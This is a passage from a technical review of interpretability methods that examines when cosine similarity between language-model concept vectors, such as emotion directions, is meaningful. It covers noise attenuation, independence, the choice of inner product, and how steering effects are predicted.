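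Some evidence suggests that features overlap more than they need to. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned sparse autoencoders with different penalties on overlap between features, and then fine-tuned the model around them. Overlap was greatest with no penalty, but accuracy on school mathematics problems was about the same at every penalty setting. They infer that features do not tend towards right angles without a penalty. But an autoencoder may split one concept into several similar features, so its features are not a reliable guide to how the model's own concepts are arranged.

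### Related concepts at right angles

A cosine of 0 can also come from similarities and differences that cancel. The introduction's invented vectors for fear, (−3, 4), and joy, (4, 3), have a dot product of −12 + 12 = 0. If the coordinates are valence and arousal, fear and joy are opposed in valence and alike in arousal, so they are related even though their cosine is 0. Comparing the vectors on each axis separately would reveal the cancellation. For concepts without known axes, researchers could split each dot product by principal component and look for large terms of opposite sign.

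Two vectors for the same concept can be almost perpendicular. Nguyen and colleagues used four methods to extract directions for whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint in the question, all from the same questions and at the same layer. Two of the methods took differences of means, one from the model's own answers and the other from template answers. The cosine between these two directions was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. The other two methods adjusted a vector step by step until it made the desired text more likely. Their vectors had cosines between −0.04 and 0.04 with the differences of means in all three models, though steering with either kind of vector had similar effects. Such low cosines are possible because many different vectors can make a text more likely, and nothing in the step-by-step procedure draws the vector towards the average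 activations.

Directly comparing concept directions from two different models also gives cosines near zero. Oskin found that the concept directions of two models that differed only in their random seed were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. A near-zero cosine is therefore informative only if both vectors were extracted from the same model by the same method, and preferably from the same layer.

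### A right angle is not statistical independence

Two readings are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. People sometimes describe perpendicular concepts as independent, but the angle does not determine this. For directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the cosine is $u^\top v$, but the covariance between the readings is $u^\top\Sigma v$, with $\Sigma$ again the covariance matrix of the activations. Take

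$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between the two directions is 0, but the readings along them have a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 each, so the readings correlate at 0.5. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees reduces the correlation to 0 and leaves the angle between them at 90 degrees.

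These activations have a variance of 3 along one principal component and 1 along the other. In general, if $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest variances along any principal component, the correlation between readings on two perpendicular directions can be as high as

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min}}$$

which is 0.5 here and 0.98 if one variance is 100 times the other. It does not take much of a tilt towards a dominant axis, either. Suppose that activations vary 10,000 times as much along one axis as along any other, and that two perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.1 with it. Their readings correlate at 0.99. The imbalance was greater still in the small Qwen model where Khan and colleagues found 99.7% of the variance in neutral text along a single component.

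The reverse can also happen. With the same $\Sigma$, the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 2) have a cosine of −0.45 but a covariance of 0. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the readings are then fully independent. (Some researchers use a different inner product, which changes which directions count as perpendicular.)

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that neither perpendicularity of two directions nor independence of the readings along them implies the other. In one of their examples, activations are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Readings along two perpendicular axes are then uncorrelated but not independent, because the squared coordinates must add up to 1. In three dimensions, if one reading is 0.9, the other must lie between −0.44 and 0.44. This dependence is negligible in thousands of dimensions, so unequal variances are the greater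 concern in practice. Teneggi and Sulam also construct activations whose readings along two non-perpendicular directions are independent.

Whether the readings along two directions are independent also depends on the texts, even though the angle between the directions is fixed. For example, readings for fear and relief might be uncorrelated across encyclopaedia articles but strongly correlated across thrillers.

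### How noise pulls a cosine towards zero

Suppose the true directions for two concepts, $a$ and $b$, are not perpendicular. The extracted vectors are $a+e_a$ and $b+e_b$, where the errors are independent of each other and have expected squared lengths $N_a$ and $N_b$. The errors add nothing to the dot product on average, but they do lengthen the vectors, so the measured cosine is about

$$\cos(a,b)\,\sqrt{R_aR_b},\qquad R_a=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+N_a}$$

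and likewise for $R_b$. The factor $\sqrt{R_aR_b}$ measures the attenuation. Researchers can estimate each reliability $R$ from a split-half check. Each half of the texts gives twice the squared error, so the cosine between the two halves is

$$r_a=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+2N_a},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R_a=\frac{2r_a}{1+r_a}$$

Dividing the measured cosine by $\sqrt{R_aR_b}$ then gives an estimate of the true one.

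Attenuation depends heavily on the number of texts used to compute each vector. If a vector's reliability were 0.99 with the 1,200 stories per emotion that Sofroniew and colleagues used, it would be about 0.88 with 90 texts and 0.45 with ten. Gangloff used up to 90 texts for each of 48 emotions, and Jeong's story-writing runs used ten or fewer in some cases. A true cosine of 0.20 would be measured as 0.20 with 1,200 texts, 0.18 with 90 and 0.09 with ten. Attenuation could therefore make related concepts look unrelated in a small study, but it would have little effect in a large one.

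Zeng and colleagues' data provide a real case. They extracted happy–sad directions separately from text and from images, in models that can generate both. In a model called UniAR, the text and image directions had a cosine of 0.47 in the middle layers. In another, Emu3.5, the cosine was close to 0. Noise is an obvious suspect, because the split-half cosines of some image directions, including the emotion ones in Emu3.5, were only 0.45 to 0.84, while those of the text directions were at least 0.91. In the worst case the reliabilities are

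$$R_{\text{image}}=\frac{0.90}{1.45}=0.62,\qquad R_{\text{text}}=\frac{1.82}{1.91}=0.95$$

and the attenuation factor is 0.77. If the true cosine in Emu3.5 were 0.47, Zeng and colleagues should still have measured about 0.36. Noise therefore cannot explain the near-zero value, although it probably lowered it a little. Text directions nevertheless shifted the emotion of Emu3.5's images, so the low cosine did not prevent them from having an effect there.

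The correction scales up the uncertainty along with the cosine. If both concepts have split-half cosines of 0.1, a measured cosine of 0.08 becomes 0.44, but a margin of ±0.03 becomes ±0.16. A corrected cosine can even exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the same correction to correlations between steering effects. After correction, one correlation of 0.41 was consistent with 1, but they describe the correction in that case as imprecise.

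The formula also assumes independent errors. A shared baseline correlates the errors and pushes cosines up, so dividing by the attenuation factor would make them too high. Finally, a split-half check detects only variation between the halves. If one author wrote all the fear texts and another wrote all the anxiety texts, differences in style could lower the cosine between the concepts without making either vector less repeatable.

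### Concepts that one direction cannot capture

Even with enough data to estimate the vectors precisely, the cosine can miss a relation if a concept takes several forms. For example, surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant. Suppose that, relative to the baseline, texts about pleasant surprises lie at (3, 2) and texts about unpleasant ones at (−3, 2), where the first coordinate is valence. With equal numbers of each, the vector for surprise is the mean, (0, 2). Its cosine with the valence direction is exactly 0, though every text is strongly pleasant or unpleasant.

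*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple check that measures the cosine between each activation difference and the average vector. In the surprise example, this cosine is 0.55 for every text. It would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way. A low value can also come from ordinary variation between texts, so the next step is to look for clusters among the differences.

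Another option is to transform the activations before averaging. Squaring the valence coordinate gives 9 for both kinds of surprise, so the two no longer cancel. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies differences of means after a non-linear transformation. It derives a condition under which they separate two classes better than ordinary differences do, measuring separation as the distance between the class averages relative to the scatter within each class.

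Some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, some models place the days of the week around a circle, which requires a plane. The plane's two perpendicular axes have a cosine of 0, and readings along them are uncorrelated if the days are equally frequent, but together they encode a single concept. A vector for "day of the week" that averages over all seven days loses the circle. If each day's vector is its difference from that average, the seven vectors add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the "day of the week" vector. An average dot product of zero therefore does not show that the individual days are unrelated to the general concept.

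For such concepts, it is natural to compare subspaces. A researcher can extract several vectors per concept and find the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. In the surprise example, the vectors from the two kinds of text span a plane that contains the valence direction, so the smallest angle is 0 degrees instead of 90. Larger subspaces also overlap more by chance. The typical cosine between a random direction and the nearest direction in a plane is $\sqrt{2/D}$, or 0.28 with 25 effective dimensions, compared with 0.20 for a single vector.

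### Unrelated, independent or not detected

If a cosine near 0 lies within the chance range, the most modest conclusion is that the study did not detect a relation. This conclusion is more useful if the researcher also reports how strong a relation the study could have detected. Luo and colleagues recommend planting directions of known alignment before drawing a negative conclusion from a steering test, to find the weakest alignment that the test detects. To do the same for cosines, the researcher can add a common component to the stored activations for both concepts, extract the vectors again, and increase the component until the cosine leaves the chance range. If that takes a planted cosine of 0.3, the study provides little evidence about weaker relations.

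Calling two concepts unrelated is a stronger claim than reporting a cosine near zero, because it means any overlap is too small to matter. The researcher has to decide in advance how much overlap would matter, such as a cosine of 0.1, and then show that the whole margin of error around the corrected cosine lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The result should hold with other texts and baselines, and the zero should not come from cancellation or from averaging over different forms of a concept. Even then, the claim only covers directions in one layer of one model, and a later layer could still combine the two concepts.

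Whether two readings are independent depends on the body of text they come from, so no cosine can establish independence. Testing for it requires new texts and a method that detects more than linear correlation. Teneggi and Sulam use a sequence of bets, which they tried on image classifiers. A bettor starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that real pairs of readings differ from the same readings paired at random. If the readings are independent, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence of dependence. Failing to reach 20 is weaker evidence of independence, because a longer run or a better betting strategy might have succeeded.

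They also test whether two readings remain dependent once others are known. In their example, "stick" may help to predict that a picture shows a dog, yet add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. Readings for fear and anxiety might likewise be dependent only because both depend on unpleasantness and arousal. If so, they would be independent among texts that match on those two, even if the cosine between the vectors is high. Only an intervention can answer the causal question of whether pushing an activation along one direction leaves the other concept's effect on the output unchanged.

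## Whether the ordinary angle is the right measure

The ordinary cosine gives every coordinate of an activation equal weight. Researchers can rewrite a network to stretch and mix these coordinates while keeping its outputs exactly the same, and doing so can change the cosines between its concept vectors. A cosine of 0.96 between fear and anxiety could therefore partly reflect the coordinates in which the model stores its activations.

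### Same outputs, different cosines

Suppose that a network computes an activation $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$. Choose any invertible matrix $D$, apply it to the activation, and undo it in the weights:

$$h'=Dh,\qquad W'=WD^{-1},\qquad W'h'=WD^{-1}Dh=Wh$$

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same. Concept vectors are differences between average activations, so $D$ changes them in the same way as it changes $h$. Take two concept vectors at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and

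$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first vector stays at (1, 0) and the second moves to (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. In general, the dot product of $u$ and $v$ becomes $u^\top Gv$, where $G=D^\top D$. Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

If a set of concept vectors is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a suitable $D$ can give them any table of cosines that independent vectors could have. The 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B lie in a 4,608-dimensional space, so the only relations that $D$ must preserve are linear dependencies, such as the vectors adding up to zero after the grand mean is subtracted. Two vectors on the same line also stay on one line, so a cosine of exactly 1 or −1 cannot change.

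Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and corrected the final classifier to match, which left every prediction unchanged. The cosine between two images' activations still changed, by an average of 0.13 in the network trained on handwritten digits and 0.05 in the one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

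The nearest neighbours also changed. For each image, Cain compared the ten nearest neighbours before and after by dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. The average was 0.72 in both networks, which Cain describes as a change in roughly 28% of the neighbours. But two lists of ten that share $m$ members score $m/(20-m)$, so 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours, and only about 16% of each list was replaced. The experiments show what an experimenter's choice of $D$ can do, but they don't measure how far training leaves the coordinates to chance.

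### Whether training settles the coordinates

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) answers this question for matrix factorisation, a simpler kind of model that streaming services and shops use for recommendations. The model gives every user and every item a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts the user's interest in the item. Doubling one coordinate of all the user vectors and halving it in all the item vectors leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

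Training can remove this freedom, depending on how it penalises large numbers. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. The first applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, which rescaling doesn't change, so training doesn't favour any particular scaling. In a special case with as many dimensions as items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. The second penalty applies to each set of vectors separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning. This fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that reasonable choices of scaling gave vastly different cosine tables for the same predictions. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

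Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to how the vectors are trained. Bouhsine argues that if training requires every item vector to have length 1, coordinates cannot be rescaled arbitrarily, because rescaling would break that requirement. Normalising after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles.

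Bouhsine's proof overlooks a case in which rescaling the coordinates preserves the vectors' lengths but changes their cosine. Two vectors at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. A third vector at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, because its length would become 1.22. Requiring unit length therefore works only if there are enough vectors in sufficiently varied directions. Ruling out matrices that mix coordinates as well as those that rescale them takes $k(k+1)/2$ vectors in $k$ dimensions, or about 10.6 million in 4,608 dimensions.

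### What a transformer's residual stream fixes

Bouhsine counts deep networks trained with weight decay and dropout among the problematic cases. A transformer's residual stream is better protected than that suggests, but the stream itself doesn't provide the protection. Because all layers share the stream, a change of coordinates has to be the same at every layer, but any invertible $D$ would work if every matrix that writes to the stream includes $D$ and every matrix that reads from it includes $D^{-1}$.

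Normalisation removes most of this freedom. In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, each layer divides the activation by its root mean square before reading it:

$$\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert/\sqrt d}$$

The output stays the same only if $D$ multiplies the length of every activation by the same factor. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling do this, and none of them changes a cosine. A language model processes far more than 10.6 million tokens in training, so the gap in Bouhsine's proof does not matter in practice here. Some older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore does not affect any layer's computation, so researchers should subtract each concept vector's average from its coordinates before measuring angles.

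The cosine is thus well defined in the residual stream, but models with quite different cosines may produce nearly the same output. Suppose that 0.1% of an activation's squared length lies along some direction. Doubling that component and halving the weights that multiply it makes the activation only 0.15% longer, so the normalised activation and the output hardly change. Yet if two concept vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with the first coordinate along that direction, doubling that coordinate raises their cosine from 0 to 0.6. Strongly anisotropic models allow many such changes, because a component common to all texts makes up most of the squared length.

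The cosine between two concept vectors can be well defined without being meaningful. Normalisation uses the ordinary inner product, but only to compute the length of each token's activation. Otherwise, layers take dot products between the residual stream and their weights, and these do not depend on the angle between two concept vectors.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* turns this kind of reasoning into a general rule. If two versions of a network compute the same function, a quantity that differs between them is not a property of the function. Different measurements survive different changes of coordinates:

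| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Which vectors are weighted sums of others, and the dimension of the space they span |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Also cosines, nearest neighbours and the participation ratio |
| Rotation only | Also lengths and distances |

The cosine between two keys is arbitrary inside an attention head, the part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on. The head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, and only the dot product of query and key affects the result. Applying an invertible matrix to the keys and undoing it in the queries preserves every dot product but can change the cosines between keys. The rotary position encoding that most current models use reduces this freedom without removing it. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting keys that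 have high cosines with others, could therefore delete the keys of different tokens in two equivalent versions of one model.

The paper suggests measuring the distance between two keys by how much swapping them would change the attention scores, averaged over real queries. This distance is the same in every version of the model because it is defined by the keys' effect on those scores.

The paper accepts the objection that the angles in a trained model are facts about its particular weights, even if other weights could have done the same job. But it argues that anyone who generalises from those angles should show that they are stable across random seeds and training runs. Jeong provides some evidence of this stability for emotion maps, having found similar tables in separately trained model families. That would be surprising if each training run had stretched the coordinates arbitrarily,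 though the agreement could still come from a bias that similar architectures and training methods share.

### The causal inner product

If outputs do not determine the inner product, a researcher needs another principle for choosing it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed that concepts which can vary independently, which they call causally separable, should be at right angles. Language and gender are causally separable, for example, because English and French each have a male and a female word for a monarch: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because the same word cannot undergo both changes at once.

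Their theory concerns the last step of the model, which combines the final activation $\lambda$ with a vector $\gamma$ for each word in the vocabulary. The probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma)$, which stays the same if we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every activation by $A^{-\top}$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom to put words and contexts into one shared space. A concept's direction is the average difference between word vectors in pairs such as "king" and "queen".

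Park and colleagues could not list enough separable concepts to work out the inner product directly, so they added an assumption. For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They prove that the following formula is then a natural candidate:

$$\langle\gamma_1,\gamma_2\rangle_C=\gamma_1^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_2$$

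Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The right-angle requirement leaves $d$ numbers undetermined in $d$ dimensions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and the formula comes from the simplest choice.

Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. If the variances along the two coordinates are 9 and 1, whitening turns the earlier vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.

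The principle that separable concepts should be at right angles determines only some of the angles between emotion concepts. Valence and arousal are plausibly separable, because there are words for all four combinations, such as "excited", "serene", "terrified" and "gloomy", so their directions should be at right angles. But the principle does not determine the angle between fear and anxiety, because they are not properties that a word can combine freely.

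### Evidence for and against it

Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of them grammatical, such as verb to past tense. Most separable pairs were nearly perpendicular, and related concepts formed visible blocks in the table of inner products. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product also worked fairly well, but it made the contrast between frequent and infrequent words similar to many unrelated concepts. The causal inner product largely corrected this. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the concepts' relations, while the causal one still worked.

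Language pairs are a useful check on the choice of inner product because some of their relations can be predicted. English-to-French ends at French and French-to-German starts there, so if the average vectors for the three languages were perpendicular and equally long, the two contrasts would have a cosine of −0.5. In LLaMA-2, English-to-French had low similarity with the other language contrasts under the ordinary inner product. Under the causal inner product, it was strongly related to the two contrasts that include French and almost unrelated to German-to-Spanish.

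The near-right angles are much weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for random, meaningless concepts and for the word vectors of an untrained model. Whitening gives all directions equal variance, which raises the effective number of dimensions in LLaMA-2 to the full 4,096, and in that many dimensions even random directions are almost perpendicular. A formula that is supposed to place separable concepts at right angles will therefore appear to succeed, because it makes almost all directions nearly perpendicular.

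Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, took this criticism into account. They computed causal inner products among 28 contrasts between eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models, and most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. Whitening alone could produce this result, so they looked at the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. Such exceptions are more informative than the right angles, provided they are larger than those found with shuffled words.

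### Word vectors and activations need different formulas

Emotion vectors come from activations, usually in the middle of a model, and not from the vectors of output words. Even at the last layer this changes the formula. Activations and word vectors transform in opposite ways, so two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ need the covariance matrix itself and not its inverse:

$$\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,v$$

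Adding $u$ to the final activation changes the score of each word by $u^\top\gamma$. The cosine based on the formula is therefore the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that $u$ and $v$ produce. Like the distance between keys, it depends on what the vectors do and is the same in any coordinates. If (3, 1) and (3, −1) were activation vectors, with the same variances of 9 and 1 for the word vectors, their cosine would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. Using the inverse covariance matrix by mistake would give 0.

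Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use this form for concepts extracted from activations, and treat it and the ordinary inner product as two options to compare. They use activations instead of word pairs because word pairs are too limited. No single word in "The earth is flat" makes it untrue, and the pair "king" and "queen" could stand for gender, the initials k and q, or adjacent playing cards.

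The difference between the formulas affects how to interpret an apparent failure of the causal inner product. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, carried concept vectors from one language to another in 17 models. They whitened the vectors, rotated them to match the other language, and undid the whitening. This beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and 51.0% of the time when they replaced the principal components of the word vectors with random directions but kept the variances. They conclude that the directions that the causal inner product singles out do not help.

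Neither version beat plain rotation more often than chance, so there was no benefit for the control to explain. Acharya and colleagues also seem to have applied the whitening meant for word vectors to activation vectors. That whitening stretches the directions that the theory would shrink. The test is therefore evidence against applying the formula unchanged to activations, but little evidence against the theory of the last layer.

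Acharya and colleagues also found that concept vectors from activations lie mostly in directions where word vectors vary little. Averaged over the models, capturing half of a concept vector's squared length takes components that carry 93% of the word vectors' variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. The two Llama 3.2 models showed almost no such gap. Directions built from pairs of word vectors tended to lie where word vectors vary more. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model moves meaning into the low-variance directions as it processes text.

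But the theory predicts this kind of contrast. According to Park and colleagues, the activation vector that changes only one concept is that concept's direction in the word vectors multiplied by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. Suppose the word vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1. The word direction (3, 1) then has 90% of its squared length along the high-variance coordinate, while the matching activation vector, (0.33, 1), has only 10% along that coordinate.

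No proof supports using any of these formulas in the middle layers. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate activations, and Lee and colleagues warn against using their results to justify claims about earlier layers. This is because dozens of later layers also use a middle-layer activation, while the word vectors describe only how the final output step uses it. An inner product based on effects would have to include all of these uses, and it would vary from text to text because later layers are not linear.

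### A right angle that means inclusion

An inner product can also give a right angle a precise meaning. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. Each concept gets a vector whose length matters, measured from the centre of the whitened word vectors. If every mammal is an animal, the theory requires

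$$(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}})\cdot v_{\text{animal}}=0$$

The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals. Moving a representation in that direction should shift probability from "lizard" to "dog" without changing the probability of animals relative to plants.

Suppose that animal is (2, 0) and mammal is (2, 1). Their difference, (0, 1), is perpendicular to animal, but the cosine between mammal and animal is 0.89. Whenever the difference is perpendicular to the broader concept's vector, the cosine equals the length of that vector divided by the length of the narrower concept's vector. The difference is not perpendicular to mammal, so checking for perpendicularity can show which concept includes the other, which a symmetric cosine matrix cannot do.

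Emotions are a natural test case, because being terrified implies being afraid. In Gemma 2 27B, the cosine between the "terrified" and "afraid" vectors is 0.933. If the same geometry held there, the "afraid" vector would be 0.933 times as long as the "terrified" vector. This prediction depends on the baseline, which has to be a point that represents neither emotion.

Park, Choe and colleagues tested the relation on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by inclusion, and used shuffled vectors as a control. Lee and colleagues point out that the control is easy to beat. If the animal vector is replaced with a random concept's vector $r$ that is perpendicular to the mammal vector and equally long, the cosine between $r$ and the mammal vector minus $r$ is −0.71. A value near 0 for the real pair therefore shows only that the mammal vector contains the animal vector.

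Averaging alone can produce this right angle. Suppose that $n$ meaningless words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, that a "broad" concept is the average of all $n$, and that a "narrow" one is the average of some of them. The dot product of the two averages is $1/n$, and so is the squared length of the broad one. The difference between the averages is therefore exactly perpendicular to the broad concept, only because one list of words contains the other. An estimator other than a plain average may behave differently, but *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024) also found the claimed right angles practically everywhere, even where there should be none. Emotion vectors would avoid this problem if the stories used for terror were not also used for fear.

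There is still evidence that models represent hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found that successive principal components separate the broad branches of WordNet first and then the finer ones, both in word2vec and in language models. It attributes the pattern to how often words appear near one another, and concludes that exact right angles are not necessary. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses a different limit of the original method, which handles only single-token concepts. To include cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, it fits a linear map from the narrower concept at an earlier layer to the broader one at a later layer.

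### Measuring the same map in several ways

Since no inner product is clearly correct in the middle layers, it makes sense to compute the map with several and keep the relations that appear in all of them. Three are practical for emotion vectors: the ordinary one, one that whitens with the covariance of activations on general text, and the correlation between the vectors' effects on word scores. The last is exact only at the final layer. Removing the main components of neutral text, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, is similar to whitening but more extreme, because it gives a few directions no weight.

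Whitening needs a large, separate body of text. If researchers whiten 171 grand-mean vectors with the covariance of those same vectors, every pair has a cosine of exactly $-1/170$, provided there are no further linear relations among them, so the cosines no longer show which concepts are similar. Even with general text, estimates of the smallest variances are unreliable, and dividing by them magnifies the errors. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance, so a report should include results for several constants. Split-half checks and shuffled-label tests also need repeating for each inner product, because whitening can give more weight to directions that contain mostly noise.

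The table illustrates the comparison using the four invented emotions. It starts from their grand-mean vectors, with valence and arousal as coordinates. One column halves valence, as whitening would if valence had four times the variance of arousal in general text. Another doubles valence, as weighting by effects would if word scores were more sensitive to valence than to arousal.

| Pair | Ordinary | Valence halved | Valence doubled |
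|---|---|---|---|
| Fear–anxiety | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Fear–sadness | −0.40 | −0.80 | 0.24 |
| Anxiety–sadness | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.55 |
| Fear–joy | −0.53 | −0.13 | −0.82 |
| Anxiety–joy | −0.87 | −0.59 | −0.97 |
| Joy–sadness | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Fear and anxiety are the closest pair in every column, and joy has a negative cosine with each of the other three. For this baseline, a researcher could report both relations with some confidence. But fear and sadness are strongly opposed in one column and mildly similar in another, so their cosine of −0.40 depends on how much weight valence gets.

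## Whether cosines predict the effects of steering

The cosine between the fear and sadness vectors depends on the choice of inner product, and the geometry alone can't show which choice is relevant to the model's computation. Steering can show what the later layers respond to. If they use the arrangement of the emotion vectors, adding the fear vector should also make the output more anxious, and it should affect anxiety more than it affects emotions further from fear.

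### The first-order prediction

Let $u$ be the fear direction and $v$ the anxiety direction, both of length 1. If a researcher adds $\alpha$ units of fear to an activation $h$, the reading along anxiety becomes

$$(h+\alpha u)\cdot v = h\cdot v+\alpha\cos(u,v)$$

With the introduction's invented vectors, adding 10 units of fear raises the anxiety reading by 9.6, lowers the sadness reading by 2.8 and leaves the joy reading unchanged. At the layer where the researcher adds the vector, these changes follow arithmetically from the cosines, whatever the vectors, so they are not evidence about the model. The researcher still has to test whether the output changes in the same proportions.

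Take some score for anxiety in the output, such as the log-odds that the model describes a character as anxious. A small push along $u$ changes this score by about $\alpha\,g\cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest. Now split fear into a part along anxiety and a part at right angles to it, $u=c\,v+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,w$, where $c$ is the cosine. As a share of what the same amount of anxiety would do, the effect of fear is

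$$\frac{g\cdot u}{g\cdot v}=c+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;\frac{g\cdot w}{g\cdot v}$$

This equals the cosine only if the second term is negligible, that is, if the part of fear that anxiety lacks has almost no effect on the anxiety score. The extraction method does not ensure this.

The formula also assumes a small push. Later layers are not linear, so the gradient changes with the text and with the size of the push. Normalisation alone can cause an effect at a cosine of 0. Suppose an activation of length 1 has an anxiety reading of 0.3, and a researcher adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to both the activation and the anxiety direction. The activation's length grows to 1.12, so after normalisation the anxiety reading is 0.27, about 11% lower. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that orthogonal directions can influence each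 other downstream, and they proposed a stricter notion, representational independence, that also accounts for non-linear effects.

### Reading directions and writing directions

Gangloff estimated the gradient $g$ for the names of concepts, averaged over ordinary texts, and calls it the writing vector, while the usual concept vector is the reading vector. The two need not be close. In two Qwen-based models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the reading vectors for emotions had average cosines of 0.06 and 0.09 with the writing vectors for the same emotions' names. For mathematical concepts, the median cosines were 0.02 and 0.01, about what unrelated directions would give (typically ±0.017 and ±0.014).

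The first-order prediction did well when Gangloff used the writing vector as the second direction. Across 48 mathematical concepts, the larger the cosine between a concept's vector and the writing vector, the better the concept's name tended to rank among the possible next tokens after steering. The rank correlations were −0.75 and −0.85 (negative because rank 1 is the top). Steering with an emotion vector put the emotion's name at a median rank between 20 and 60, while most mathematical names stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands.

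These figures suggest when the cosine between two concept vectors reliably predicts the effect of steering. In the larger model, $g\cdot v$ is about 0.09 times the length of $g$ for an emotion. If the rest of the fear vector were unrelated to $g$, the second term in the formula would typically be about 0.13 for a cosine of 0.5, so the cosine would predict the effect fairly well. For a mathematical concept, where the ratio is 0.01 instead of 0.09, the second term would typically exceed 1 and outweigh the cosine. However, the rest of the fear vector is unlikely to be completely unrelated to anxiety, so 0.13 is probably too low.

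*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a concept's alignment with the model's output projection predicted how strong the effect of steering was. Across 24 concept families in five models, the rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.91.

The prediction applies to small pushes, which in practice may have no measurable effect. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding the vector of a broader mathematical concept raised that concept's reading in the finished text only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the length of a typical activation. Above that range, the text became incoherent.

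### Shifting a word along one scale

Kozlowski and colleagues ran the most direct tests of the prediction. They built 28 directions, called semantic scales, from opposites such as kind–cruel in the embedding tables of three Gemma-3 models, then shifted a word's starting vector along one direction by 35% of the vector's length. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associates winter more with "kind" or "cruel". They averaged the answers over ten pairs of opposites per scale and both orders of the two words.

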